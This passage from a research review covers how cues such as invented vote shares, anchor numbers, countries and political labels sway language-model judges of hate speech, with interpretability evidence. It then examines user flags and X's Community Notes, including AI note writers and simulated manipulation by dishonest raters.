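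The newer studies make it plausible that invented votes on hate speech would sway current language models less than they swayed GPT-3.5, and would sway some decision models at least as much. Neither conclusion follows directly, because choosing between two answers differs from labelling a post in several ways.

A model judging two answers can compare them directly, but a model judging a single post has to decide how bad a post must be to count as hateful. A vote may change that threshold, which could shift the verdicts on a whole set of posts in one direction. Pairwise tests call the two options A and B, so they have no equivalent of the word "hateful", which seems to have influenced FlanT5-XXL separately from the vote. Hate speech is also partly a matter of social judgement, so a model may have better reason to trust a vote on a post than a vote on whether a calculation is correct.

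The pairwise tests also covered a narrower range of claims. Lukassen and colleagues always claimed that a majority of at least 60% supported the worse answer. They did not test the small minorities that raised FlanT5-XXL's hate-label share. They cite an earlier test of Jev, mostly on tasks other than judging answers, in which an observer's opinion flipped 12.1% of decisions and two unrelated sentences flipped 4.6%. This suggests that other people's opinions also influence Jev outside pairwise comparisons.

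Where the claim appears may also matter. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote cues, such as appeals to popularity, into the answers themselves. Six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Almost all kinds of altered answer scored lower on average than the originals.

Those results are hard to interpret because the rewriting may have made the answers worse. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping only versions that GPT-4o rated at least 9, yet in the final test GPT-4o gave the versions with factual errors an average of 4. Still, a judge could reasonably distrust an author who boasts of popular support while trusting the same figure in a note from the platform, so a moderation test should try the claim both in the author's text and in a platform note.

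The vote-share experiment on posts needs repeating with current language models and decision models. It should include both wordings and the full range from 0 to 100%, with repeated prompts and an irrelevant number as controls. CREHate would be a good source of posts because each has 25 annotations, which provide real votes. Researchers could calculate the vote share from some of the annotators, use the others to determine the correct label, and give the model either the real share or one taken from another post. A good judge would become more accurate with the real shares, and the swapped shares would show how much accuracy it loses when the votes are false.

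## How the cues act inside the model

Prompt experiments can show that a cue changes a model's verdict, but the change could have several causes, each of which might need a different remedy. Researchers have therefore started to measure and alter activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. This requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

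### Four possible explanations

The shift may come from associations the model learned from its training text. If people often write about a country with contempt, naming that country could make the model's judgement more contemptuous. If so, the shift should already appear in the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and should resemble patterns in real text.

Post-training could instead add a preference, for example because the people who rated the model's answers favoured certain views. If so, the shift should appear or change between the pretrained version and the finished one. Occhipinti and colleagues found such a change for racial and gender profiles. Wongso and colleagues traced most of the bias in decision models' ratings of places to the underlying language models, but their result can't show which explanation is right, because the Gemma model they used had already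 been post-trained.

A model may also treat every statement in a prompt as relevant. This often helps, because people rarely mention a number or a country for no reason. If so, an irrelevant cue should act much like a relevant one. But in the larger models that Huang and colleagues tested, unrelated numbers affected far fewer answers than comparisons did, which counts against a strong version of this explanation. The two tests used different criteria for an effect, so their results are only roughly comparable.

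Finally, a model may copy or favour numbers that are already in the prompt. Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024), in *CBEVAL*, proposed that anchoring occurs because models pick up patterns in a prompt, so that high numbers in the prompt lead to high numbers in the answer. In one of their tests, a model had to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar after reading that a friend had guessed 750. It chose 800 from the options 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The model could not copy the guess, because 750 was not an option, so it must have favoured a value near it. That was also a reasonable choice, because the guess was the only evidence about the jar.

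If copying explained the effect of a number, that effect would be the same whatever the number counted. FlanT5-XXL's responses to invented votes contradict this. Copying also can't explain the effect of a country or a political identity.

### A multiple-choice test of anchoring

Owusu and colleagues have traced anchoring in the most detail, using their 100 multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included a slot-machine number or, in the control version, a row of Xs. The model chose by letter from nine options, which included the correct answer and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

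Before a model writes a letter, it gives each letter a score called a logit. The researchers measured how far the correct answer was ahead of the anchor's answer:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor's answer)

Suppose that with the control prompt, the correct answer has a logit of 5.0 and the anchor's answer has a logit of 3.0, so m is 2.0. The odds in favour of the correct answer over the anchor's are then e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. If the slot-machine number changes the logits to 4.6 and 4.1, m falls to 0.5 and the odds fall to about 1.6 to 1. The model still chooses the correct answer, but the change in m of −1.5 shows the anchor's influence.

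The table shows the average results. Its first two columns of figures give the shift in the model's average answer as a percentage of the range of the options.

| Model | Answer, low anchor | Answer, high anchor | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | −11.2 | +13.4 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | −14.1 | +20.2 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
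| Llama 3.1-8B, pretrained | −3.5 | +4.2 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruction-trained | −6.3 | +2.3 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

Both pretrained models showed anchoring, so anchoring does not require post-training. Instruction training, a form of post-training, increased the average shift in three of four comparisons but made the shifts less consistent. With low anchors, the pretrained Qwen's answers moved in the expected direction on 98 questions, compared with only 75 for the instruction-trained version.

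The change in m is an imperfect measure of anchoring. Across questions, its rank correlation with the shift in the average answer ranged from 0.18 to 0.75 and was lowest for the instruction-trained Llama with high anchors. The researchers' account of the pathways therefore explains anchoring only to the extent that m measures it.

### Swapping signals between two runs

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer's components are attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each word. Each component sends signals to components in later layers, and these connections can be treated as separate.

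To find the connections that carry the anchor's influence, Owusu and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the anchored prompt, and record the signals in both runs.
2. Estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in m. The estimate combines how much the connection's signal differs between the runs with how sensitive m is to that signal. Researchers call this attribution patching, and it is much faster than testing every connection separately.
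3. Run the control prompt again. Keep the original signals in the highest-ranked connections, and replace all the others with signals from the anchored run.
4. Check how much of the gap in m the kept connections recover.

The last step uses this formula:

recovery = (m with the swap − m anchored) / (m control − m anchored)

In the example above, m was 2.0 with the control prompt and 0.5 with the anchor. If m is 1.7 after the swap, recovery is (1.7 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.8, so the selected connections account for 80% of the anchor's effect on m. Recovery exceeds 100% if the swap moves m past the control value.

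### What the anchoring pathways have in common

Keeping the top 5% of connections recovered at least 68% of the effect in seven of the eight cases, and 41% in the eighth. Random sets of the same size recovered almost none of it.

The researchers also ranked whole components. Their overall score averages recovery over sets of different sizes, with a maximum of 1. Connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and components ranked the same way scored 0.60 to 0.71. The researchers conclude that anchoring depends more on the pathways between components than on a few biased components. However, connections are smaller units and can be selected more precisely, which would explain part of the difference.

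Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both. A ranking based on one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, with overall scores of 0.93 to 0.98. The exact ranking seems to be noisy. For low anchors in the instruction-trained Llama, the top 5% of connections from the high-anchor ranking recovered 81% of the effect, twice as much as the top 5% from the low-anchor ranking.

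Shared pathways suggest that the model carries high and low numbers towards the answer in the same way. This is consistent with copying, but equally consistent with treating every statement as relevant, since a useful number might travel along the same pathways. Repeating the experiment with a useful hint in place of the slot-machine number would test whether it does. Another useful test would be whether the options next to the anchor gain probability, because literal copying would favour only the anchor's own option. The measure m doesn't cover the other options.

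Instruction training changed which connections mattered most. The pretrained and instruction-trained versions shared about 65% of their top connections, but a ranking from one version did not always work in the other. For low anchors in the pretrained Qwen, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the effect when chosen by the model's own ranking and 29% when chosen by the instruction-trained version's ranking. Rankings generally transferred better for high anchors. Owusu and colleagues advise developers to recheck any remedy after post-training.

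### Whether anchoring happens in early layers

Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which swaps signals directly instead of estimating the result. They ran the model normally, ran it again with a corrupted input, then restored the original signal at one word and one layer to see how far the answer recovered. They tested only the instruction-trained Llama 3.1-8B, on ten questions where it had shown anchoring.

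The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer only through layers in the first half of the model. The words naming the subject of the question mattered about as much or more. The model's first reply, in which it judged whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor, had hardly any effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and that more balanced information in the prompt might weaken it.

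The pathway study also found the strongest contributions fairly early in Llama, but in Qwen they came from the middle and later layers. "Shallow" may therefore describe anchoring in Llama better than anchoring in general.

The result for Llama has another possible explanation. Attention heads pass information from earlier words to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Once they have passed on the anchor, restoring the signal at the anchor's own position makes no difference, even if later layers still use the information at the end of the prompt.

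Huang and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for mentions of the anchor and found them more often on questions where the model showed clear anchoring. This is consistent with the model treating the number as relevant, but its reasoning may also have mentioned the anchor more often when it had little other information about the question.

### Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

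Valencia-Clavijo divided the prompt into four fields: the scene (such as a roulette wheel), the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the number. The model received every combination of these fields, and the number's contribution was the average change in the logarithm of an answer's probability when the number was added. This method doesn't look inside the model. Some combinations also contain broken sentences, such as one that leaves out the number the wheel landed on.

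A higher anchor usually raised the models' estimates, but the number's contribution did not always rise with it. In GPT-Neo-125M it often fell.

This mismatch is probably weak evidence about anchoring, because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers from 0% to 100%. If a higher number doubles the probability of every answer, its contribution rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), but the estimate doesn't move because the answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. A number could also make high answers more likely and low answers less likely without changing the average contribution.

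Shaikh and colleagues applied a similar method to individual words. In the jellybean prompt, the friend's guess of 750 contributed second most to the answer, after the option the model chose. This method can show that a number influenced an answer, but not whether the model copied the number or treated it as evidence. Valencia-Clavijo likewise makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

### Political leaning in a model's activations

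Research on political cues mostly uses probes. A probe is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property such as a politician's ideology from a model's activations.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three older 7-billion-parameter models to write statements by 552 American politicians. The researchers trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict the politician's liberal–conservative score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. For politicians not used in training, the best probe's predictions in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was about 0.15.

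Probes trained only on politicians also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This suggests that the models represent a general left-to-right scale, and have not just memorised facts about each politician.

Kim and colleagues then altered the activations while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. Pushing the activations in the conservative direction generally made the texts more conservative. The correlation between the strength of the push and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found that a similar method changed models' political answers in several languages.

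In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1-8B's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, the probe scores the Republican tweet as more Republican about 94% of the time. Tam also pushed the activations towards one party or the other while the model completed 150 sentences. When the sentence began "Medicare for All would", a push to the left produced praise for a fairer system, while a push to the right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers".

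Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but two of the paper's five examples don't fit that description well. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. A push to the left made it oppose adding judges to the Supreme Court, and it cited an apparently invented quotation from Barack Obama. Removing the partisan signal did not reliably produce neutral text either, since the model then described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care.

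### How a persona changes associations

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested whether a political persona changes how a model relates concepts to one another. They told eight instruction-trained models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then used the models' activations to place 9,493 common words on scales such as good–bad and liberal–conservative.

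In Llama 3.1-8B without a persona, a word's position on the liberal–conservative scale was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad scale (r = 0.02). With a persona, words nearer that persona's end of the political scale tended to be nearer the good end of the good–bad scale (r = 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one).

The researchers compared these changes with real political language by training simple word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two personas correlated with the differences between the two sets of text, at 0.64 on average. This is the most direct evidence that political cues draw on associations learned from text. It doesn't rule out that post-training also contributes, because the study didn't include any versions of the models without post-training.

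These internal changes also seem to affect the model's answers. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one scale, such as soft–hard, while it rated words on another, such as good–bad. The resulting shifts in the ratings matched the associations of the persona Llama had been assigned more closely than those of the opposite persona.

Personas had much more effect on controversial statements than on uncontroversial ones. The researchers trained three kinds of probe to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones while the model had no persona. When the model was then given a persona, the probes stayed highly accurate on uncontroversial actions. But for actions that conservatives typically endorse, such as some involving gun ownership, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% with the liberal persona and 67 to 97% with the conservative one. This fits the University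 of Queensland's hate-speech results, in which personas disagreed far more about political posts than about general ones.

### Coordinates and judgements of places

Models also represent where places are. Gurnee and Tegmark showed in 2024 that a probe can use a language model's activations for a place name to predict the place's latitude and longitude. According to Kim and colleagues, a linear probe did this as well as a more flexible one.

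This doesn't show that a model uses the coordinates to judge the people who live there. A low rating for a poor country's residents could come from associations with the country's name rather than its position on the map. Researchers could test this by altering the coordinates inside the model, leaving the name unchanged, and checking whether the rating changes. No one seems to have run this experiment on ratings of residents.

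Decision models also make poor use of coordinates in the prompt, as their results on species photos showed. In another test, Wongso and colleagues gave the open models only a location's coordinates and asked which of 62 kinds of building or land use was most likely there. The models were right at most 4.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing and 17.2% for a small model trained on locations. However, Wongso and colleagues did not probe these models, and reading coordinates in a prompt is a different task from recalling them for a named place.

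### Why a readable signal may not affect a verdict

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations. The probe learns from its own labelled examples how to extract that information, and the model may never use it in the same way. For example, a probe might detect from the activations that a post uses British spelling, even if spelling doesn't affect whether the model calls the post hateful.

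Tam's results contain a gap of this kind. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right only 64.4% of the time. If the probe's scores for each party follow a bell curve, a simple cut-off on those scores would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly. Tam suggests that the model uses the extra information implicitly, in its tone and choice of sources, but the gap shows only that the model did not fully use it when answering directly.

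Altering the activations is a stronger test because it can show that a signal affects the output. Kim and colleagues found that changes to the later layers had almost no effect on the text, even though the most predictive attention head in Vicuna was in layer 24 of 32. The effect can also depend on the task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found that political directions identified by probes carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating votes.

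Even a successful alteration doesn't prove that an ordinary cue works through the same signal. Tam's pushes were 15 to 30% of the overall size of the activations, and a political label in a prompt may cause a much smaller change or a different one. The direction may also represent several things at once. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that measuring politics on a single axis can confuse one concept with another.

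To show that a political source label works through a particular signal inside the model, researchers would have to run the prompt with the label and replace only that signal with its value from the same prompt without the label. If the verdict then went back to what it was without the label, that signal would be part of how the label changes the verdict. Owusu and colleagues ran a similar test for numbers, but the political studies did not. Those studies mostly examined generated text or ratings of single words rather than verdicts on posts.

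### Whether the cues share a mechanism

No study found so far traces country, political and numerical cues to one mechanism. They could share one if models tend to treat everything in a prompt as relevant. The results of existing experiments can't be combined to test this idea because the experiments use different models, tasks and measures.

Owusu and colleagues' method could test this directly. One model would judge the same posts with a country, a source label or a number in the prompt, and researchers would look for the connections that carry each cue's influence on the choice between "hateful" and "harmless". They would then check whether the connections found for one cue also recover the effect of another, as they did for low and high anchors. As a control, they would again need a neutral sentence of the same form.

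## Community flags as evidence and as a target for manipulation

The experiments on claimed majorities mostly used invented votes, but platforms have real reports from users, called flags, that a post breaks the rules or misleads. How much a flag should count depends on who sends it and why. Flags influence what a platform does with a post, so some people have a reason to send false ones.

### How much one flag counts

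Suppose 10% of posts are hateful, and a user flags 60% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless posts they see. Out of 1,000 posts, this user would flag 60 of the 100 hateful ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones. A post this user flags therefore has a 60/150 = 40% chance of being hateful.

The effect of several flags is easier to calculate with odds. Before anyone flags the post, the odds that it is hateful are 1 to 9. Each flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.6/0.1 = 6, so flags from three such users multiply them by 6³ = 216. The odds are then 216 to 9, or 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%.

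Multiplying like this is valid only if the flags are independent, meaning that among hateful posts, and also among harmless ones, one user's flag doesn't make another's more likely. If one person sends all three flags from different accounts, the platform has only one opinion and the probability stays at 40%. If people would have flagged the post whatever it contained, because they dislike its author, the flags are not evidence that it is hateful and the probability stays at 10%.

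| Flags on the post | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it is hateful |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | 6 | 40% |
| Three independent flags | 216 | 96% |
| Three copies of one opinion | 6 | 40% |
| Flags unrelated to the content | 1 | 10% |
| Three flags, with a 5% chance that they are copies | 40 | 81% |
| Three flags, with a 20% chance that they are copies | 14 | 61% |

The last two rows are closer to a platform's situation, since it rarely knows whether flags are independent. Even a slight suspicion that they are copied matters a great deal, because three independent users would all flag a harmless post only once in 1,000 times (0.1³), while three copies of one opinion would appear on one harmless post in ten. So when a harmless post gets three flags, copying is the more likely explanation, even if copying is rare in general.

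### What a percentage leaves out

Users who see a post and don't flag it also provide evidence. In the example, a user leaves 40% of hateful posts and 90% of harmless posts unflagged, so each user who doesn't flag the post multiplies the odds that it is hateful by 0.4/0.9 = 4/9. If ten independent users see a post and three flag it, the odds are 216 × (4/9)⁷ to 9 and the probability is about 8%, which is lower than before anybody saw the post.

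With these flagging rates, a share of flags below about 31% lowers the probability that a post is hateful, and a higher share raises it. The number of users also matters. When 75% of users flag the post, the probability is 91% if that means three out of four users, and almost 100% if it means 15 out of 20.

A bare percentage in a prompt doesn't show how many people saw the post, how readily they flag harmless posts, whether they acted independently or how common hateful posts are. Models can still change their verdicts in response to such a figure, as the vote-share experiments showed.

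Users also flag posts on some subjects more often than others. *Request a Note* (2026) examined 98,685 posts on X for which users had requested a fact-check. The requesters emphasised political posts that the people who write the fact-checks neglected, and the two groups' choices also differed along party lines. If users flag political posts more readily whether or not the posts are misleading, a flag is weaker evidence that a post is misleading when the post is political.

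### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's Community Notes is the best-documented system for combining the judgements of many users. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes, rather than the posts, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows successful notes under the posts and doesn't remove a post because of its note. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

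With a simple majority vote, the larger political side could decide which notes appear. X instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Its core algorithm predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the generosity of the rater and i_n is the helpfulness of the note. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings alone, but in practice the scale runs roughly from political left to right. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product f_u × f_n is positive and the predicted rating goes up.

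Suppose μ is 0.17 and all raters are equally generous, with i_u = 0. The table compares two notes.

| | Helpfulness i_n | Viewpoint f_n | Rating by a rater at +0.8 | Rating by a rater at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.21 |

If nine out of ten raters have a viewpoint score of +0.8, note B has the higher average rating, at 0.65, but the algorithm attributes most of that popularity to a shared viewpoint. The basic rule requires a note to have a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, so X would show note A but not note B.

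Notes also need a fair number of ratings, because the algorithm pulls the helpfulness value towards zero when there are few. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives this value as i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97), where k is the number of ratings and r is the average rating after subtracting the parts due to the raters and their viewpoints. To reach 0.40, a note with 10 ratings needs an r of 0.76, and one with 50 needs 0.47.

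This requirement partly protects against chance and small groups of supporters, but it keeps many good notes from appearing. Laprevotte's test covered 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, and X showed about 11% of them. In data up to January 2025, notes appeared on average 26 hours after the post, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it.

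### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI programs that propose notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an outside study of the first seven months, counted 27 AI accounts. Human contributors still rate every note, and their ratings determine which ones appear.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works at scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues belong to the team that runs Community Notes, and they also operate its largest AI writer, the Grok-based Community Writer. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed as helpful, but received only 22% of the ratings.

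It uses few ratings partly because one of its models skips posts that are unlikely to receive a helpful note, and another deletes notes that receive poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. The 22% figure therefore doesn't show that raters agree on its notes more quickly. Miller and colleagues also did not control for differences between the posts that different writers choose.

The evidence that AI writers extend the system's coverage is better. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. Helpful notes per day rose 86% in the year after the first AI writer started.

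Users influence the Community Writer before they rate its notes. Their requests determine which posts it receives, and it filters its drafts less strictly when demand for a note is high. One of its writing models is given a list of the sources that users suggested most often. Another model, which screens the drafts, is given up to 200 recent notes and whether each succeeded or failed. Any of these cues could change a model's judgement. Miller and colleagues report the whole system's performance, but not how much a popular source or a large number of requests changes a draft.

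### Ratings of model-written notes by viewpoint

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

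The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model.

| Rater's viewpoint | Human notes | Model-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that model-written notes get better ratings across the political spectrum. This is clearly true of the left and the centre, but the difference on the right is small enough to be due to chance. In an analysis that treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right and reverses beyond that. On the left, it lasts almost to the end of the scale. The estimates for the extremes are uncertain because they depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

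Despite the better ratings, X showed a smaller share of the model's notes (13%, against 18% of human notes). One likely reason is that AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then had an average helpfulness of 0.21, a modest advantage over the 0.18 for human notes. People who rated both a model-written note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time.

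Raters more often praised the model's sources, but they also more often considered its notes unnecessary (37% against 26% of critical ratings). This often happened when the model took a joke or an opinion literally. All these figures measure what contributors found helpful, which may differ from what is accurate.

### Grok's drafts in Collaborative Notes

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which people help to revise a model's draft. Grok writes the drafts, according to the Engadget article *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes from the first three months in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*.

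The process starts when a contributor with a good record flags a post. Grok then receives the post, its comments and any existing notes, and drafts a new note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Once the draft has at least five ratings, the usual algorithm scores it. The system can then write a new version that takes some of the suggestions into account.

Concrete suggestions had the most influence. The system adopted 38% of those that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. The revisions generally improved the notes, though not every one did. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller improvements.

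Still, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. This is probably due in large part to a shortage of raters. The median collaborative note had 5 raters across all its versions, while other AI-written notes had 12 and human notes had 23. Each new version also needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. Raters of collaborative notes were also more polarised than those of other notes, which makes agreement between the two sides harder.

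The low success rate may make the method look weaker than it is, because collaborative notes covered different posts. About three quarters of these posts had no other note, and they may have been harder to check or less widely seen.

### Popularity and quality on Weibo

Data from the Chinese social network Weibo suggest that likes, comments and reposts would be a poor way for a platform to judge what its users think. Weibo has its own user-written notes, but the company reviews them and decides which to display. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 42,853 of these notes from August 2023 to July 2026 and compared each note's scores for qualities such as evidence and objectivity with its total likes, comments and reposts.

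The correlation between engagement and quality was only 0.068, so engagement accounts for roughly half a percent of the variation in quality. Most of the quality scores came from a model whose work people had checked, and errors in those scores could have weakened the correlation. But the researchers tested other models on data with human reference scores, and there the correlation was even closer to zero, at −0.006.

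Some models overestimate the link between a note's quality and its engagement, which is very weak in the real data. When Fan and colleagues had models predict both from the text of a note, the two predictions had a correlation of 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.23 for DeepSeek V4.1. Qwen3.6 came closest to the real data, with 0.09. If the link also works in the other direction, these models might judge a note more trustworthy after being shown that it was popular, but the study did not test this.

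Ratings and flags may still be useful despite the Weibo result. A like can mean agreement, amusement or support for the author, and a good note that few people saw will have few likes. Engagement is therefore weak evidence of a note's quality, and it is also easy for manipulators to inflate.

### Which signals outsiders can influence

Manipulation can lead a platform to take down a harmless post (wrongful removal) or to leave up a hateful or misleading one (wrongful protection). The table summarizes the signals that people outside the platform can influence.

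| Signal | Who can influence it | What makes this costly | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's own text | Its author | Very little | Wrongful protection |
| Flags | Any user | The number of separate accounts and the record each one needs | Wrongful removal |
| Ratings of notes | Contributors | The time it takes to qualify and build a record | A misleading post keeps no note, or an accurate post gets a bad one |
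| Stated source or location | Whoever supplies the information | Little if users supply it themselves, more if the platform verifies it | Either |

False flags can cause both errors. Suppose 5% of users flag everything by a particular author, and the others behave as in the first example. Users then flag 62% of the author's hateful posts and 14.5% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 4.3, so the probability that a post with one flag is hateful falls from 40% to 32%. If 20% of users flag everything by the author, that probability is 21%. A platform that ignores this will remove too many of the author's posts, while one that responds by distrusting all flags will miss some hateful posts.

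The absence of flags can also mislead, even without manipulation. If all the members of a group share the same prejudice, nobody may flag a hateful post, and a platform that treats a lack of flags as approval would protect it.

### Simulating biased and dishonest raters

Researchers can't easily measure how often Community Notes makes mistakes from real data, because nobody knows for certain which notes are helpful and which raters are honest. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, avoided this problem by simulating raters and notes. They assigned each note a true helpfulness and a viewpoint, generated ratings, and ran X's open-source algorithm from June 2025 on them. Their main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as ratings are on X.

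In an easy test, where all raters were honest and rated every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and only 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. When raters were still honest but the pattern of ratings was realistic, it withheld 30 to 40% of the helpful notes even under good conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in generosity. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful, again without any manipulation.

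Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters who marked down helpful notes. When these raters targeted all helpful notes, the system stopped publishing any of them once dishonest raters made up about 12% of all raters. When they targeted only one side's notes, the threshold was about 20%, probably because they rated the other side's notes honestly and did less damage overall. At that threshold, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. Polarisation and a preference for rating one's own side lowered the critical share of dishonest raters to as little as 5%.

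X has a filter meant to remove such raters, which excludes anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's final decisions less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while dishonest raters were few. Once there were enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings matched those decisions and the filter no longer excluded them. Any defence that measures honesty by agreement with the result has this weakness.

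The simulation is good evidence of this weakness but less informative about X today. X has since added a second scoring model, and Truong and colleagues tested only attempts to suppress notes, not attempts to promote bad ones. The percentages also describe failure of the whole system, and affecting a single note could take far fewer people.

### Two replies to these problems

Laprevotte proposes a different rule for publishing notes, which compares a new note's ratings with those of earlier notes on eight measures, such as support and opposition from each side. The new note appears if it does at least as well on every measure as five notes that X has already published, and no rejected note does at least as well as the new one. It must also have a minimum amount of support, and must still pass if one strongly negative rating is added.

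In a replay of X's data, the rule published 75% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. It published the notes they had in common a median of 0.9 hours sooner than X did. To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's notes.

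Adding the rule to X's existing system makes it harder for a coordinated group to suppress a note but easier to promote one, because the system then publishes notes on less evidence. Laprevotte suggests also checking whether a note would still pass without some of its support. This check lessens the weakness but makes the rule slower and reduces the number of notes published.

The second reply keeps X's general approach but changes how much weight each person's ratings carry. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) have the algorithm learn how closely each person's ratings follow the quality of the notes. They report that this produces reliable scores from fewer ratings and makes the system more resistant to manipulation.

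### Weighting people by their record

How much a flag should count depends on the flagger's record. A flag from a user who flags 60% of hateful posts and 10% of harmless ones multiplies the odds that a post is hateful by 6. If the user instead flags 30% of harmless posts, the flag only doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 10% to 18%. A flag from a user who flags both kinds equally often should have no weight. A platform can estimate these rates from past flags if it has reliable verdicts on the posts.

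X already does something similar. It gives more weight to requests for notes from users whose earlier requests led to helpful notes. It also lets AI writers propose more notes if their success rate is higher, up to 50 a day at 10% and up to 500 at 20%.

Reliable verdicts against which to judge users' records are hard to find. If the platform judges users by how often they agree with the majority, it punishes people who are right when most others are wrong, and gives everyone a reason to guess what the majority will think. This method also fails when dishonest users are numerous enough to decide the outcome, as in the simulation. Ratings from randomly chosen people, like those that Laprevotte used, are a better standard because a group can't choose which posts or notes its members receive. New users also need some weight, or the system will depend on a small and possibly unrepresentative group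 of veterans.

### Detecting coordination

A platform that recognises three flags as copies can count them as one, which lowers the probability in the example from 96% back to 40%. This is usually better than ignoring them, since even a copied opinion may contain some evidence.

However, coordination is hard to distinguish from ordinary behaviour. When somebody shares a hateful post to criticise it, many people may see and flag it within minutes. The same share led them all to the post, but each may still judge it independently, so counting their flags as one would discard good evidence.

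Truong and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden fall in the share of published notes from one side. This requires knowing which side each note is on. The algorithm's own estimates become less accurate when there are many dishonest raters, so the platform would need another way to classify the notes.

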